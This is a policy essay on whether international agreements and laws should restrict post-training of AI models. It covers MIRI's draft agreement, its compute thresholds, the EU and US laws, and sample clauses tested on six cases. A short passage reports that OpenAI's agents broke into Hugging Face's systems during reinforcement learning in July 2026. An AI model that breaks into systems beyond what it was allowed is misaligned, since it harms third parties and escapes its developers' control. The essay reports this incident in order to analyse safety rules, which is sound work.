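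Reasoning training has had a broader effect. In 2025, Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* applied the same measure to pairs of models. It fitted a curve relating pre-training compute to test scores, then used the curve to estimate how much compute a model without reasoning training would have needed to match its reasoning counterpart. OpenAI's GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much to match o1 on difficult science questions. Across models and tests, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central value of about 10. About 10 percent of the benchmarks showed no improvement, including one that tests identifying where a photograph was taken. Epoch AI calls the estimates highly uncertain, partly because outsiders have to guess which models share the same pre-training.

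Some of that gain comes from thinking for longer. Epoch AI compared two versions of Anthropic's Claude, testing the newer one with and without extended thinking, and attributed roughly half of the gain to training and half to the longer answers. Because the two factors multiply, an even split of a tenfold gain would be about threefold from each. Extended thinking also made the model's output 10 to 20 times longer, so a drafter who wants to isolate the effect of training should compare the models at equal output length. But that comparison would miss the part of training that teaches the model to make good use of a long answer.

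People who think of post-training as elicitation still consider it important. Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* compares it to a Formula 1 season, in which the best teams gain more from changes to the car during the year than from a new chassis. One of its examples is an open model whose average test score rose from 35 to 48 while most of its pre-training stayed the same.

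### Whether the gains will continue

If gains from reinforcement learning required enormous amounts of compute, a cap on training runs would limit them and a drafter could worry less about elicitation. Toby Ord argues in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that they will soon require that much. In the AIME charts OpenAI published when it launched o1, using 100 times as much compute on each answer raised the score from about 20 to 80 percent, while using 100 times as much compute for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33 to 66 percent. At that rate, going from 20 to 80 percent takes 10,000 times as much training compute. The training curve for o3, OpenAI's next reasoning model, was similar, rising from about 26 to 88 percent over a 10,000-fold increase.

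Ord then compares this with pre-training, where each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times as much compute as the one before. Earlier studies suggest that matching such a step by using more compute on each answer takes about 1,000 times as much. Reinforcement learning needs twice as many powers of ten as that, so matching the step takes a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning compute.

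On this account, the early gains added little to total training compute only because reinforcement learning started from almost nothing. A tenfold increase might take the total from 1.01 to 1.1 times the pre-training amount. Under an agreement with a compute limit, a developer whose pre-training used 90 percent of the allowance could still make that increase. But once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pre-training, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Writing in November 2025, Ord expected perhaps one or two more jumps beyond GPT-5 that would add little to the total. Epoch AI reported that year that compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, so reinforcement learning could not have remained a small share of the total for long.

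In *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), Epoch AI agrees with Ord that much of the benefit comes through longer answers but doubts that his 10,000-fold figure is reliable. The figure rests on a few points read off charts that were mostly published without numbers for compute. Better training methods could also change the slope. In one comparison at much smaller scale, a newer method raised scores more than twice as much as GRPO did for each tenfold increase in compute. If frontier training became twice as effective in this sense, Ord's 10,000-fold increase would shrink to 100-fold, and his millionfold increase to 1,000-fold. Longer answers also get cheaper. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, the cost of scoring about 27 percent fell roughly threefold in eight months. Epoch AI adds that reinforcement learning has enabled models to do some tasks that earlier models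 could not do with any amount of thinking time.

Commenters on the earlier forum version of Ord's essay, *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), disagreed about what the trend means. One thought current reinforcement learning is mostly elicitation, while another thought models are more likely learning new skills. A third pointed out that public comparisons cannot separate the possible causes, because successive products can differ in base model, post-training and test settings all at once.

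The dispute about the slope matters more to a drafter than Ord's exact figures, because a compute cap can't stop a laboratory from finding a method with a steeper slope.

### Abilities nobody has elicited yet

Aaron Scher, the first author of MIRI's draft agreement, argues that nobody knows how much existing models could do. For example, he sees no way to disprove the claim that a strong team with four years and a tenth of the compute used to pre-train the best existing systems could use them to automate 95 percent of current AI research tasks, though he expects most people who worry about AI risk to reject it. Developers replace each model within months or a year, long before anyone has explored what it can do, and they keep changing the tasks they care about. He thinks the last models that researchers fully elicited were BERT, a 2018 language model, and its relatives, which thousands of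 people worked on for years. He finds it plausible that several years and thousands of independent efforts would be enough to automate almost all of today's AI research with existing systems, without new pre-training.

The lack of a known upper limit on latent ability is not evidence that the true limit is high. "Automating 95 percent of AI research tasks" is also ambiguous, and on a loose reading it may already be close to true. Developers have applied a lot of reinforcement learning to tasks that can be checked automatically, so models may have little hidden ability left on those tasks. For messier work, one could set a rough limit by assuming that, with enough effort, a model could do it as well as it does the tasks it has practised. That would still leave a lot of room for improvement where models have had little practice.

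Scher also uses "elicitation" broadly, to include fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and methods not yet invented. Under a definition that holds the model's parameters fixed and limits the number of attempts, much of this would be extension. Whichever term applies, if he is right, a halt to pre-training alone would leave several years of progress available from existing models, and some of that progress could be in AI research itself.

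### The case for leaving elicitation alone

People who would exempt elicitation can argue that the base model limits how much anyone can gain from it. A scaling study, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), supports part of this argument. It found that, for a fixed amount of reinforcement learning, models that were better at predicting text after pre-training got higher first-attempt scores. Models that had seen more pre-training data also improved faster. Halting pre-training would therefore make reinforcement learning less productive than it would be if pre-training continued.

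But neither finding implies a fixed ceiling, since scores also rose with the amount of reinforcement learning. Even where a ceiling exists, it can be far above the model's usual performance. For the base model on which Yue and colleagues compared six algorithms, perfect elicitation would have multiplied the first-attempt score by nearly seven. The ceiling may also rise because, as a commenter on Ord's essay noted, developers can train models on the best results of long, compute-intensive thinking. What one model does rarely and with a lot of compute can then become the starting point for the next.

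Another argument for an exemption is that outsiders could get the same improvement from models whose parameters are already public. The cost is low: Davidson and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning typically costs less than 1 percent of the original training cost, and sometimes less than 0.01 percent. For GPT-4, whose training compute cost an estimated $50 million, those shares are $500,000 and $5,000. In *Position*, a 2026 paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, Goemans, Altman and colleagues add that methods for building a more capable system around a model spread freely once people know them, and that groups with few resources have already built such systems.

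This argument does not apply to models that their developers have kept private, because eliciting more from one of those produces something that outsiders could not have made. The argument also assumes that outsiders know the elicitation method. Running a published method on a public model adds little to what the world can do, but publishing a better method raises what everyone can get from every public model. Goemans and colleagues find that most systems built on frontier models do not meaningfully advance the capability frontier, though a few do. They cite Google DeepMind's Big Sleep, which gave a language model a code browser and a debugger and became the first such agent to discover a previously unknown software vulnerability.

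A ban on elicitation would also block useful applications. Davidson and colleagues mention a company that uses post-training enhancements to automate accounting. Developers also use post-training to teach models to refuse dangerous requests. Products already in use could continue under a ban, so the loss would mainly be future applications and repairs to existing models.

The weight this deserves depends on how narrow the improvement is. Training a model to handle one firm's invoices is unlikely to help it design a better training algorithm. But reasoning training improved scores on about nine in ten of the benchmarks Epoch AI examined, so a drafter who permits it for its benefits also permits a fairly general gain. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks mostly contain tasks with clear answers, where reasoning models do best, so the gain in ordinary work may be smaller.

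### Three purposes and three answers

Under a rule to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people in nearly all intellectual work, it hardly matters that the laboratory discussed earlier used a public recipe to double a small base model's score in mathematics. Much stronger systems already exist, and the training brought nobody closer to surpassing them. The same procedure would matter if the model were one of the strongest in existence, especially if the training made it reliable at long research tasks. A small improvement at each step could then turn an assistant into a system that completes projects, including projects to find better training methods. Ord's estimates are somewhat reassuring because a compute cap would rule out the huge training runs he describes, but it would not rule out the better methods that concern Scher. A drafter with this purpose has good reason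 to count elicitation on the strongest models and on AI research tasks as advances, and can probably exempt most of the rest.

If the purpose is to freeze abilities at today's level, a doubled score is an advance even if the ability was latent. But the drafter must say whether the freeze covers every model or only the best one. If it covers only the best, weaker models may catch up quickly. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability halves about every two months. At that rate, a developer limited to a thousandth of the compute behind today's best model would match it in about 20 months. The rate might fall under an agreement, since developers of small models can now often learn from stronger models that keep improving. A freeze that covers every model would be hard to achieve by restricting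 training alone. Goemans and colleagues describe a public model with 4 billion parameters that performed as well as larger reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o3-mini, when run with more computation per answer.

An elicited ability matters for a rule against misuse if it changes what attackers can obtain. Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers ask "what capabilities can an actor with given resources elicit over a given timespan?" If the base model and the recipe for eliciting the ability are both public, the laboratory's training run gives attackers little beyond convenience. If the model is private and the laboratory sells access to it, attackers may gain a great deal, depending on the safeguards.

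The type of attack matters too. Someone breaking into a computer can try hundreds of exploits automatically, so a success rate of one in 256 may already be dangerous, and training mostly reduces the number of attempts needed. Someone following a model's instructions for making a pathogen can't practically work through 255 failed laboratory procedures, so the increase in reliability may be most of the danger, even if the base model had the knowledge all along. Davidson and colleagues propose a safety buffer for this reason. A developer would apply its protections before a model reached the level considered hazardous, because somebody might later close the remaining gap with a cheap enhancement.

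## How existing drafts and laws treat post-training

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, which is meant to prevent superintelligence, restricts post-training in two articles. Article IV limits the size of training runs, and Article VIII restricts research into better methods. Neither mentions elicitation, so how much of it the agreement would stop depends on the definitions, the numerical limits and a few adverbs.

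### Three limits on training runs

Article II defines a training run as any computational process that optimises an AI's parameters, including pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It defines post-training as a training run after a model's pre-training. Any training of an AI that existed before the agreement came into force also counts as post-training.

| Size of run | Post-training | Other training |
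|---|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No oversight | No oversight |
| 10²² to 10²³ FLOP | Needs approval | Needs approval |
| 10²³ to 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden | Needs approval |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden | Forbidden |

To get approval, a developer must submit its code, its data and a FLOP estimate before training starts. Inspectors from both the United States and China must agree in writing, and the run may use only techniques on an approved list.

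Scher and colleagues give a practical reason for the lower limit on post-training. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and had released the parameters of many of them. Governments can't realistically stop people from using those models, but they can prevent large modifications to them. The limit therefore depends on how much computation a modification uses, regardless of its effect. It would prohibit a run of 2 × 10²³ FLOP that only made a model more reliable, but could allow a run of 5 × 10²² FLOP that taught it something new.

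A laboratory probably could not defend an oversized run by proving that it only elicited latent abilities. Under Article II, unauthorised AI development that breaks the Article IV limits "shall be assumed" to have the aim of creating superintelligence.

According to the commentary, the 10²³ limit is meant for models from before the agreement, but Article IV forbids any post-training run above that size, including on new models. Developers would have a way around this limit for new models, because the definition of pre-training includes reinforcement learning done before any adaptation to a particular task or field. A developer who did general reinforcement learning earlier, in what many teams now call mid-training, could argue that the higher 10²⁴ limit applied. This wouldn't work for older models, because all further training of those counts as post-training.

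Article IV has no rule for adding up the compute used in separate runs. Ten runs of 9 × 10²² FLOP on the same model would total 9 × 10²³, nine times the limit, without any one of them exceeding it. The inspectors could refuse to approve the later runs, but the article doesn't require them to.

The agreement treats distillation especially leniently, even though distillation is the kind of training with the clearest evidence of extending capabilities. Of the three amounts of computation behind a distilled model, the definition of a training run clearly covers only the student's own training. A developer could therefore train a new student from scratch on the outputs of a much larger model from before the agreement, and the student would still have the full 10²⁴ allowance.

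### Would DeepSeek-R1's training have been legal?

In early 2025, before DeepSeek published the details of its training, Epoch AI estimated that reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1 took about 6 × 10²³ FLOP. That would be six times the post-training limit, so the agreement would have forbidden it. The details DeepSeek later published suggest a much lower figure.

As described earlier, the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero used about 5.3 million sampled answers. The underlying model uses 37 billion parameters for each token. By a common rule of thumb, generating a token takes about 2 operations per parameter and training on it takes about 6. If the answers averaged 10,000 tokens, the total is

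5.3 million × 10,000 × 37 billion × 8 ≈ 1.6 × 10²² FLOP

Even with an average of 30,000 tokens, the total would be about 4.7 × 10²², less than half the limit. DeepSeek-R1 itself had further rounds of reinforcement learning, which would add to the total, but those might count as separate runs under Article IV. This rough calculation leaves out some of the work, but it suggests that inspectors could have approved the best-documented example of large-scale reasoning RL.

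The experiments behind the debate about elicitation were far smaller. The longest GRPO run by Yue and colleagues used about 460,000 answers from a model with 7 billion parameters. At 10,000 tokens per answer, which is probably too high, the run used about 2.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, around a fortieth of the amount at which monitoring begins. The laboratory that doubled a small base model's mathematics score would also be far below that amount, so under Article IV both could go ahead without telling anyone.

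The limit on post-training also fits poorly with the limit on unmonitored hardware. The agreement lets people keep up to 16 H100s (NVIDIA AI chips), or the equivalent, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues calculate that such a cluster would take 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. They consider two years long enough to make an illegal run impractical. But at the same speed, the cluster would reach the post-training limit of 10²³ FLOP in 73 days, at least if the model is small enough to fit on it.

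MIRI explains its thresholds in a separate post, and its reasoning is mainly about new models. Nobody knows how much computation it takes to train a superintelligence, so the agreement would rest on a gamble that 10²⁴ FLOP is not enough with the algorithms and data available when it begins. MIRI compares this to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, when the driver should brake. It also expects better methods to make a run of 10²⁴ FLOP more productive by the time an agreement takes effect, which it imagines would be one to two years later.

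Post-training an existing frontier model carries a different risk. Such a model may already have been trained with a hundred times as much computation as the agreement would allow for a new one. If Aaron Scher is right that researchers have explored only a small part of what existing models can do, another 10²³ FLOP could elicit much more ability from it. The 10²⁴ FLOP limit doesn't protect against this, because the most compute-intensive part of the training is already done.

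### Old methods and new ones

Article IV lets a Coalition Technical Body decide what goes on the agreement's technique whitelist, its list of approved methods. MIRI says the whitelist would probably allow monitored runs to use algorithms that existed before the agreement. If inspectors found a newer algorithm, that would be evidence that somebody had broken the research restrictions.

This distinction between old and new methods is much easier to apply than the distinction between elicitation and extension, because inspectors can compare the training code with a list. But the two distinctions give different results. GRPO is an old method, so a developer could use it on a frontier model up to the size limit, whether it made an existing ability reliable or added a new one. The graded training by Cai and colleagues, which appeared to extend what models could solve with some help from a teacher,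 would also be old by the time any agreement began. A new method that only achieved the same elicitation more efficiently would not be on the list.

The whitelist applies only above 10²² FLOP. A developer could use a new method in a smaller run without an inspector seeing it, though developing the method might still violate Article VIII.

The preference for old methods makes some sense in a rule meant to prevent superintelligence. People have already tried those methods, so their results are at least partly known, and Scher and colleagues worry most about a sudden improvement from an unfamiliar one. This reasoning is weaker at scale, because nobody can know in advance what an old method would do with the strongest model and the largest legal run, particularly on long tasks.

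MIRI acknowledges that a threshold could be meant to prevent superintelligence or to stop all progress beyond today's best models. Someone worried about job losses might prefer to stop all progress, since even marginal improvements could affect employment. MIRI's goal is to prevent superintelligence. It recommends keeping new models below today's frontier only as a precaution, because it doesn't know how far above the frontier the danger begins.

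### Two versions of Article VIII

A related text, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appears on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, who argue that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would cause human extinction. It shares most of its structure with the agreement, including the limits of 10²², 10²³ and 10²⁴ FLOP, but the draft treaty's Article IV has no whitelist. A developer reports a planned run to an international agency and can go ahead if the agency does not reply or ask for more time within 30 days.

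The two versions of Article VIII differ more. The agreement restricts improvements to training methods for general-purpose systems that would "significantly increase model capabilities toward superintelligent performance", or would "dramatically reduce" the computation needed to develop such systems. The *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* version restricts improvements that "would improve model capabilities or the efficiency of AI development, deployment, or use". It sets no minimum size for an improvement and does not require the improvement to lead towards superintelligence. It would cover a method that raised first-attempt scores by one point if developers could use that method to create frontier models.

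| Work | Agreement | Treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Running a published reinforcement learning recipe unchanged | Not restricted | Not restricted |
| Inventing a recipe that modestly improves reliability | Probably not restricted | Restricted |
| Inventing a recipe that makes the strongest models reliable at AI research | Restricted | Restricted |
| Inventing a better way to prompt or sample from a model | Restricted only if it materially advances towards superintelligence | Not restricted |

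The training clauses in both versions cover improvements to methods, so they do not apply to a laboratory that uses a known recipe. The laboratory with the doubled mathematics score could go ahead under either text, because Article VIII does not cover its work and its run is too small for Article IV. Most ordinary post-training is not "restricted research", even when it makes models more capable.

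In the second row, the treaty restricts elicitation and the agreement probably doesn't. Greater reliability would count as improved capability on any natural reading of the treaty, so nobody has to decide whether a gain came from new abilities or from better use of old ones. This makes the rule easier to apply, but it also means the rule covers a huge amount of harmless work. In the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies version of Article II, the definition of relevant methods includes data curation and tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. A researcher who found a slightly better way to remove duplicates from training data could therefore be doing restricted research.

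Under the agreement, someone has to judge whether an improvement is significant and whether it leads "toward superintelligent performance". A supporter of the elicitation view could argue that better elicitation never does, because it leaves the model within its existing limits. An opponent could reply that becoming reliable at long research projects is itself a large step towards superintelligence. The text supports either argument, and it doesn't explain how to treat a method that researchers have tested only on a small model, where it brings nobody nearer to superintelligence, but that might work as well on the largest models.

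The agreement also permits research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, as long as it does not advance general abilities towards superintelligence. The treaty's Article VIII has no such exemption. A new training method for a medical model might fall outside Article VIII's restrictions if it were no use for frontier models, but many methods that work in one field also work in others.

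Both texts leave the hard cases to officials. A Research Controls division would sort restricted research into Controlled, which researchers may do under monitoring, and Banned. It could also revise the definitions as circumstances changed. If delay would be dangerous, the head of the agency could change them immediately for up to 30 days. After that, the change would need the Executive Council's approval. The agreement's council would initially consist of the United States and China, each with a veto, while the treaty's would have 15 members and could decide by majority.

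This flexibility is useful because the evidence on reinforcement learning keeps changing. But the officials would still need a test for deciding whether a new post-training method belonged under Controlled or Banned, and neither text provides one.

### Prompting and other uses of a finished model

Someone may elicit more from a model without training it, by using a better prompt, more attempts or a different sampling method, as Karan and Du did with power sampling.

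Article II of the treaty defines "methods used to create frontier models" to include post-training but exclude methods that do not change a model's parameters, such as prompting. The treaty's main restriction depends on this definition, so if two teams produced the same improvement in the same model, one with a new reinforcement learning method and the other with a new sampling method, only the first would have done restricted research.

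This doesn't seem to be what the drafters wanted. In the notes to Article VIII, If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies describes a ban that covers better algorithms for pre-training, post-training and inference (running a finished model). According to the notes, the article includes the words "development, deployment, or use" because the boundaries between these stages may blur, as with AlphaGo, the 2016 Go-playing system, which does not fit neatly into today's stages. Those words do cover some work on inference, such as a new network design that makes a model cheaper to run. But they describe the effect of an improvement, and the definition still limits which methods the clause covers, so a better prompt is outside it.

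The agreement has the same definition in Article II, but its Article VIII no longer uses the defined phrase and refers instead to methods for training general-purpose systems. Prompting is not a training method either. However, Article VIII opens by restricting research that would "materially advance toward ASI" and introduces its examples with "includes", so an official could read the opening to cover a powerful new way of running models. The treaty's closed list leaves less room for that reading.

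In their commentary on Article XIII, on testing, Scher and colleagues note that a new prompting method might make an old AI perform much better on an important measure, and that the technical body should keep track of advances in elicitation. The body could then propose lower FLOP limits or a wider definition of restricted research. Lower limits would add a margin of safety for new models, but they would not affect an existing model that had suddenly become more useful. Scher and colleagues also acknowledge that if developers had already trained a model that could cause a catastrophe in use, governments would need controls on inference as well as training, and that these would be more invasive.

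There is a reasonable case for exempting prompting, since millions of people write prompts, no inspector could watch them all, and a ban would interfere with ordinary use of AI. But the exemption would also cover an expert team building software that runs hundreds of copies of a model on one research problem. That work has little in common with ordinary prompting except that the model's parameters stay fixed.

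### The 2026 versions

MIRI's *Summary*, a shorter account of the agreement published in May 2026, repeats the three thresholds and the main wording of Article VIII. It describes post-training above 10²³ FLOP as prohibited, without limiting this to models from before the agreement. That matches the text of Article IV, but not the reason the original commentary gives for the prohibition.

In the July 2026 conference version, Scher and colleagues kept the 10²² and 10²⁴ limits and the whitelist. They did not mention the separate limit on post-training in the main text, and they referred readers to the full report for the articles. Someone who read only the conference paper could conclude that a developer may post-train an existing frontier model with almost 10²⁴ FLOP, ten times what Article IV allows.

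Scher and colleagues describe the agreement's purpose more broadly in their announcement of the original report. They write that because nobody knows where the point of no return is, the agreement "effectively halts all work that pushes the frontier of general AI capabilities". That would presumably forbid making the world's best model more reliable, whereas under Article VIII, whether this was allowed would depend on how large the improvement was and whether it came from a new method. Negotiators who started from this draft would have to choose between the broader ban and Article VIII's test.

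### Laws that count post-training

Existing laws impose safety duties on large developers but do not ban research or training. They are still useful to a drafter because legislators also had to decide when further training changes a model enough that the law should treat it differently.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The act's recitals count pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data towards the total. That count could include some of the computation used for distillation that MIRI's definition may miss.

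The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models address companies that modify someone else's model. The Commission wanted to cover only modifications that significantly change a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough test, it treats the modifying company as the provider of a new model if the modification took more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If the company can't find out the original figure, the cutoff is a third of the relevant legal threshold, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model with systemic risk.

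DeepSeek-V3, the model beneath R1, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so the one-third threshold would be 10²⁴. Another company could have repeated R1's reinforcement learning on it without crossing that threshold, even by Epoch AI's higher estimate of 6 × 10²³ FLOP for that training. The test works poorly when a small amount of training has a large effect. Epoch AI estimates that the reasoning training that turned GPT-4o into o1 probably took less than a tenth of the original computation. A company that did the same to another developer's model would have changed its capabilities significantly by any ordinary standard, but would fall well short of the threshold.

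California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. A developer that used 9.5 × 10²⁵ operations for pre-training would therefore cross the threshold by using another 6 × 10²⁴ for reinforcement learning. Developers above the threshold must report serious safety incidents, among other duties, and the largest companies have further duties.

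New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also uses a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. The version that the legislature passed in 2025 separately covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the computation for the new model cost more than $5 million. Coverage therefore depended partly on the teacher model, which a count of the student's FLOP leaves out. The legislature later amended the act to bring it closer to California's law.

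| Rule | Threshold | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI agreement, monitoring | 10²² FLOP | Run needs approval |
| MIRI agreement, post-training | 10²³ FLOP | Run forbidden |
| MIRI agreement, all training | 10²⁴ FLOP | Run forbidden |
| EU, modified models | A third of the original model's training | Modifier becomes a provider |
| EU, systemic risk | 10²⁵ FLOP | Additional safety duties |
| California and New York | 10²⁶ operations | Safety and reporting duties |

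MIRI's post-training limit is a thousandth of the California threshold. A commenter on MIRI's post warned that policymakers would resist a limit so far below anything they now consider frontier AI. The commenter suspected that the existing thresholds were based more on political feasibility than on safety analysis, and MIRI replied that it had concentrated on safety. The two rules also have different purposes. A law that assumes development will continue can set a high threshold for reporting duties, but a limit meant to stop development has to be below the point of danger, wherever that is.

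Adding post-training computation to a running total identifies large developers reasonably well, since a company that has used 10²⁶ operations is large however it divided them between pre-training and post-training. The total is less useful for measuring what post-training achieved, because a developer at half the threshold could double its model's reliability with one percent more computation without changing its legal position.

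### Company rules

Under earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic had to reassess a model's dangerous capabilities after a fourfold increase in effective computation, a measure that includes better algorithms, or after six months' worth of fine-tuning and other elicitation improvements had accumulated. Anthropic counted these improvements in calendar time because it had no better way to measure their effect. It replaced that policy in February 2026.

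A time-based trigger covers better prompts, tools and sampling methods, which a FLOP count misses. But six months of work may produce very little or a great deal. Epoch AI's central estimate of a tenfold gain from reasoning training is well above the fourfold increase in Anthropic's other trigger. If a gain like that came in the first month, a rule based only on time would leave it unexamined for another five. The six-month trigger led to an assessment, not a ban, so Anthropic could tolerate setting it off for work that turned out to be harmless.

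OpenAI's pauses in 2026 applied to reinforcement learning itself. In July, its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused deployment-focused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. According to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026), it also held back its largest planned frontier reinforcement learning run until August 28. In September, it called for safety cases (structured arguments that an activity is acceptably safe) before frontier reinforcement learning runs continue.

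These measures did not depend on whether the training would elicit an existing ability or add a new one. In reinforcement learning with tools, a model acts while it is still being trained, so it can do damage before anyone has measured what it learned. A safety case for such a run would have to cover the model's behaviour during training as well as the finished model's abilities, even if the training only made an existing ability more reliable.

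## Writing the rule: five tests applied to the same cases

A pause like OpenAI's stops particular training runs but still lets researchers look for better training methods. Anyone drafting a research restriction has to decide whether it covers the runs, the search for methods, or both, because a test that works for one may be useless for the other.

### Restricting a run or restricting a method

A laboratory changes one model when it applies a known recipe once, but if it publishes a new elicitation method, anyone who has a base model can use it. Suppose a new method takes just under 10²² FLOP per model. Applying it to 100 models would require no approval for any of the runs, even though together they would use nearly 10²⁴ FLOP, about the size at which the agreement by Scher and colleagues forbids any single run.

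Limits on runs also do little to stop people from finding such a method. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate that around half of the innovations in Meta's Llama 3 and in DeepSeek-V3 took fewer than eight H100s to develop, or about 10²¹ FLOP. Scher knows of no way to find every cluster of that size. A limit on runs mostly affects the last stage of the search, when researchers need larger experiments because many ideas that work on a small scale fail on a large one.

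A rule about methods has to cover what people write and teach, which raises problems that a limit on runs avoids. Until 1996, the United States controlled cryptography under its arms-export rules, which covered descriptions of methods as well as finished products. When Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, wanted to publish an encryption algorithm with its source code, the State Department told him the code was a munition and he needed a licence. A federal district court ruled in his favour in 1996, holding that source code is speech. An American ban on publishing training algorithms could face the same objection.

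### Five sample clauses

None of the following sample clauses comes from an existing law or draft agreement. "Further training" means any change to the parameters of an existing general-purpose model. "The original model" is the model as it stood when the rule took effect.

| Test | Sample clause |
|---|---|
| Method | No developer may use reinforcement learning in further training. |
| Compute | No developer may put more than 10²³ FLOP into the further training of a model, or more than 10²² FLOP without approval. The count includes all earlier further training of that model and the generation of training data. |
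| Measured effect | No developer may carry out further training that enables a model to solve, within 256 attempts, more than 5 percent of the designated problems that the original model failed to solve in 1,024 attempts. |
| Purpose | A developer may carry out further training only to adapt a model to a specific application named in advance, or to prevent harmful use. |
| Novelty | A developer may carry out further training only with methods on the approved list. |

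The FLOP limits come from Scher and colleagues, with an added rule for counting separate runs together. The 5 percent figure is a placeholder. The designated problems would test general abilities such as mathematics, programming and research.

### Six cases

1. A laboratory applies a published reinforcement learning recipe, unchanged, to a publicly available model, using 5 × 10²² FLOP.
2. A researcher invents a reinforcement learning algorithm that raises a model's pass@1 but not its pass@256. The test run takes 10²¹ FLOP.
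3. A company trains a general-purpose model with 7 billion parameters on a million answers from a much stronger model.
4. A laboratory spends 2 × 10²³ FLOP on a long run of reinforcement learning with problems of graded difficulty, using a published method. The model gains a general skill that the original model did not show in 1,024 attempts.
5. A developer uses a published reinforcement learning algorithm and 10²⁰ FLOP to train a model to refuse harmful requests.
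6. A medical software company uses a published reinforcement learning algorithm and 10²¹ FLOP to train a model to find errors in prescriptions.

| Case | Method | Compute | Measured effect | Purpose | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Known recipe | Forbidden | Needs approval | Depends on the result | Forbidden | Allowed |
| 2. New algorithm | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |
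| 3. Distillation | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed |
| 4. Long curriculum | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed |
| 5. Refusals | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| 6. Medical task | Forbidden | Allowed | Probably allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

No case gets the same answer from all five tests, so the choice of test matters at least as much as any number in the clause.

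### Names and FLOP counts

The method test is the easiest to write and probably the worst of the five. It forbids refusal training and the medical run but allows distillation, the method most clearly shown to extend what a model can do. A method's name is a poor guide because, as Li and Liu argue, much depends on where the training data come from.

A developer could also avoid the clause by choosing a different procedure. Refusal training would become legal if the developer wrote example refusals and fine-tuned on those. Rejection fine-tuning, in which a model trains on its own correct answers, has some of the same effects as reinforcement learning but goes by a different name. A drafter could widen the clause to cover any training on outputs selected by a score, but it would then also cover ordinary fine-tuning on text that a program had filtered for quality.

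The compute test has the opposite problem, because it usually allows small runs regardless of what they do. It forbids the long curriculum only because that run was large. If a laboratory could teach the same skill to a smaller model with a hundredth of the computation, the run would take 2 × 10²¹ FLOP and need no approval.

Distillation stays below the approval threshold even though the sample clause counts the compute used to generate the teacher's output. Suppose the million answers average 10,000 tokens and the teacher, like DeepSeek-V3, uses 37 billion parameters for each token. By the earlier rule of thumb, generating the answers takes about 7.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP and training the student takes 4.2 × 10²⁰. The total is about 1.2 × 10²¹, roughly an eighth of the amount that needs approval. If the clause also counted the teacher's own training, the total would exceed 3 × 10²⁴, and nobody could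 legally distil from such a model. Even a shop would be forbidden to fine-tune a small model on a few hundred of the teacher's replies to customers.

The compute test also has no version for research, because an idea doesn't use a certain number of FLOP the way an experiment does. A separate clause would have to cover the invention in case 2.

### Measuring the effect

Only the measured-effect test directly applies the distinction between elicitation and extension. It permits the new algorithm and the refusal training but restricts distillation and the long curriculum.

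Its main difficulty is that a developer finds out whether a run was legal after finishing it, when the model already has the new ability. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit training by what the finished system can do, but they limit computation instead because nobody can confidently predict a new AI's abilities before training it.

*The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* makes a similar point about proposals to ban artificial general intelligence (AGI). If the law defines the forbidden system as whatever could cause human extinction, nobody can enforce it in time. The essay recommends precise thresholds like those in nuclear safeguards, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. It would set them for dangerous abilities, such as a system's ability to copy itself without human help, on the grounds that companies will find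 ways around limits on computation. But the nuclear comparison seems to favour limits on computation. Inspectors can weigh plutonium before anyone builds a bomb, and they can estimate a training run's FLOP before it starts, but they can't test an ability until training has produced it.

American biosecurity policy offers a partial solution. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) ends federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, which makes a virus or other biological agent more dangerous. According to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*, the policy covers research that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" certain outcomes, if the research could also have serious consequences for society. A training rule with the same wording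 would cover runs meant to produce a new ability, runs that unexpectedly produced one, and runs with a substantial risk of producing one. The third condition would let officials refuse a run in advance.

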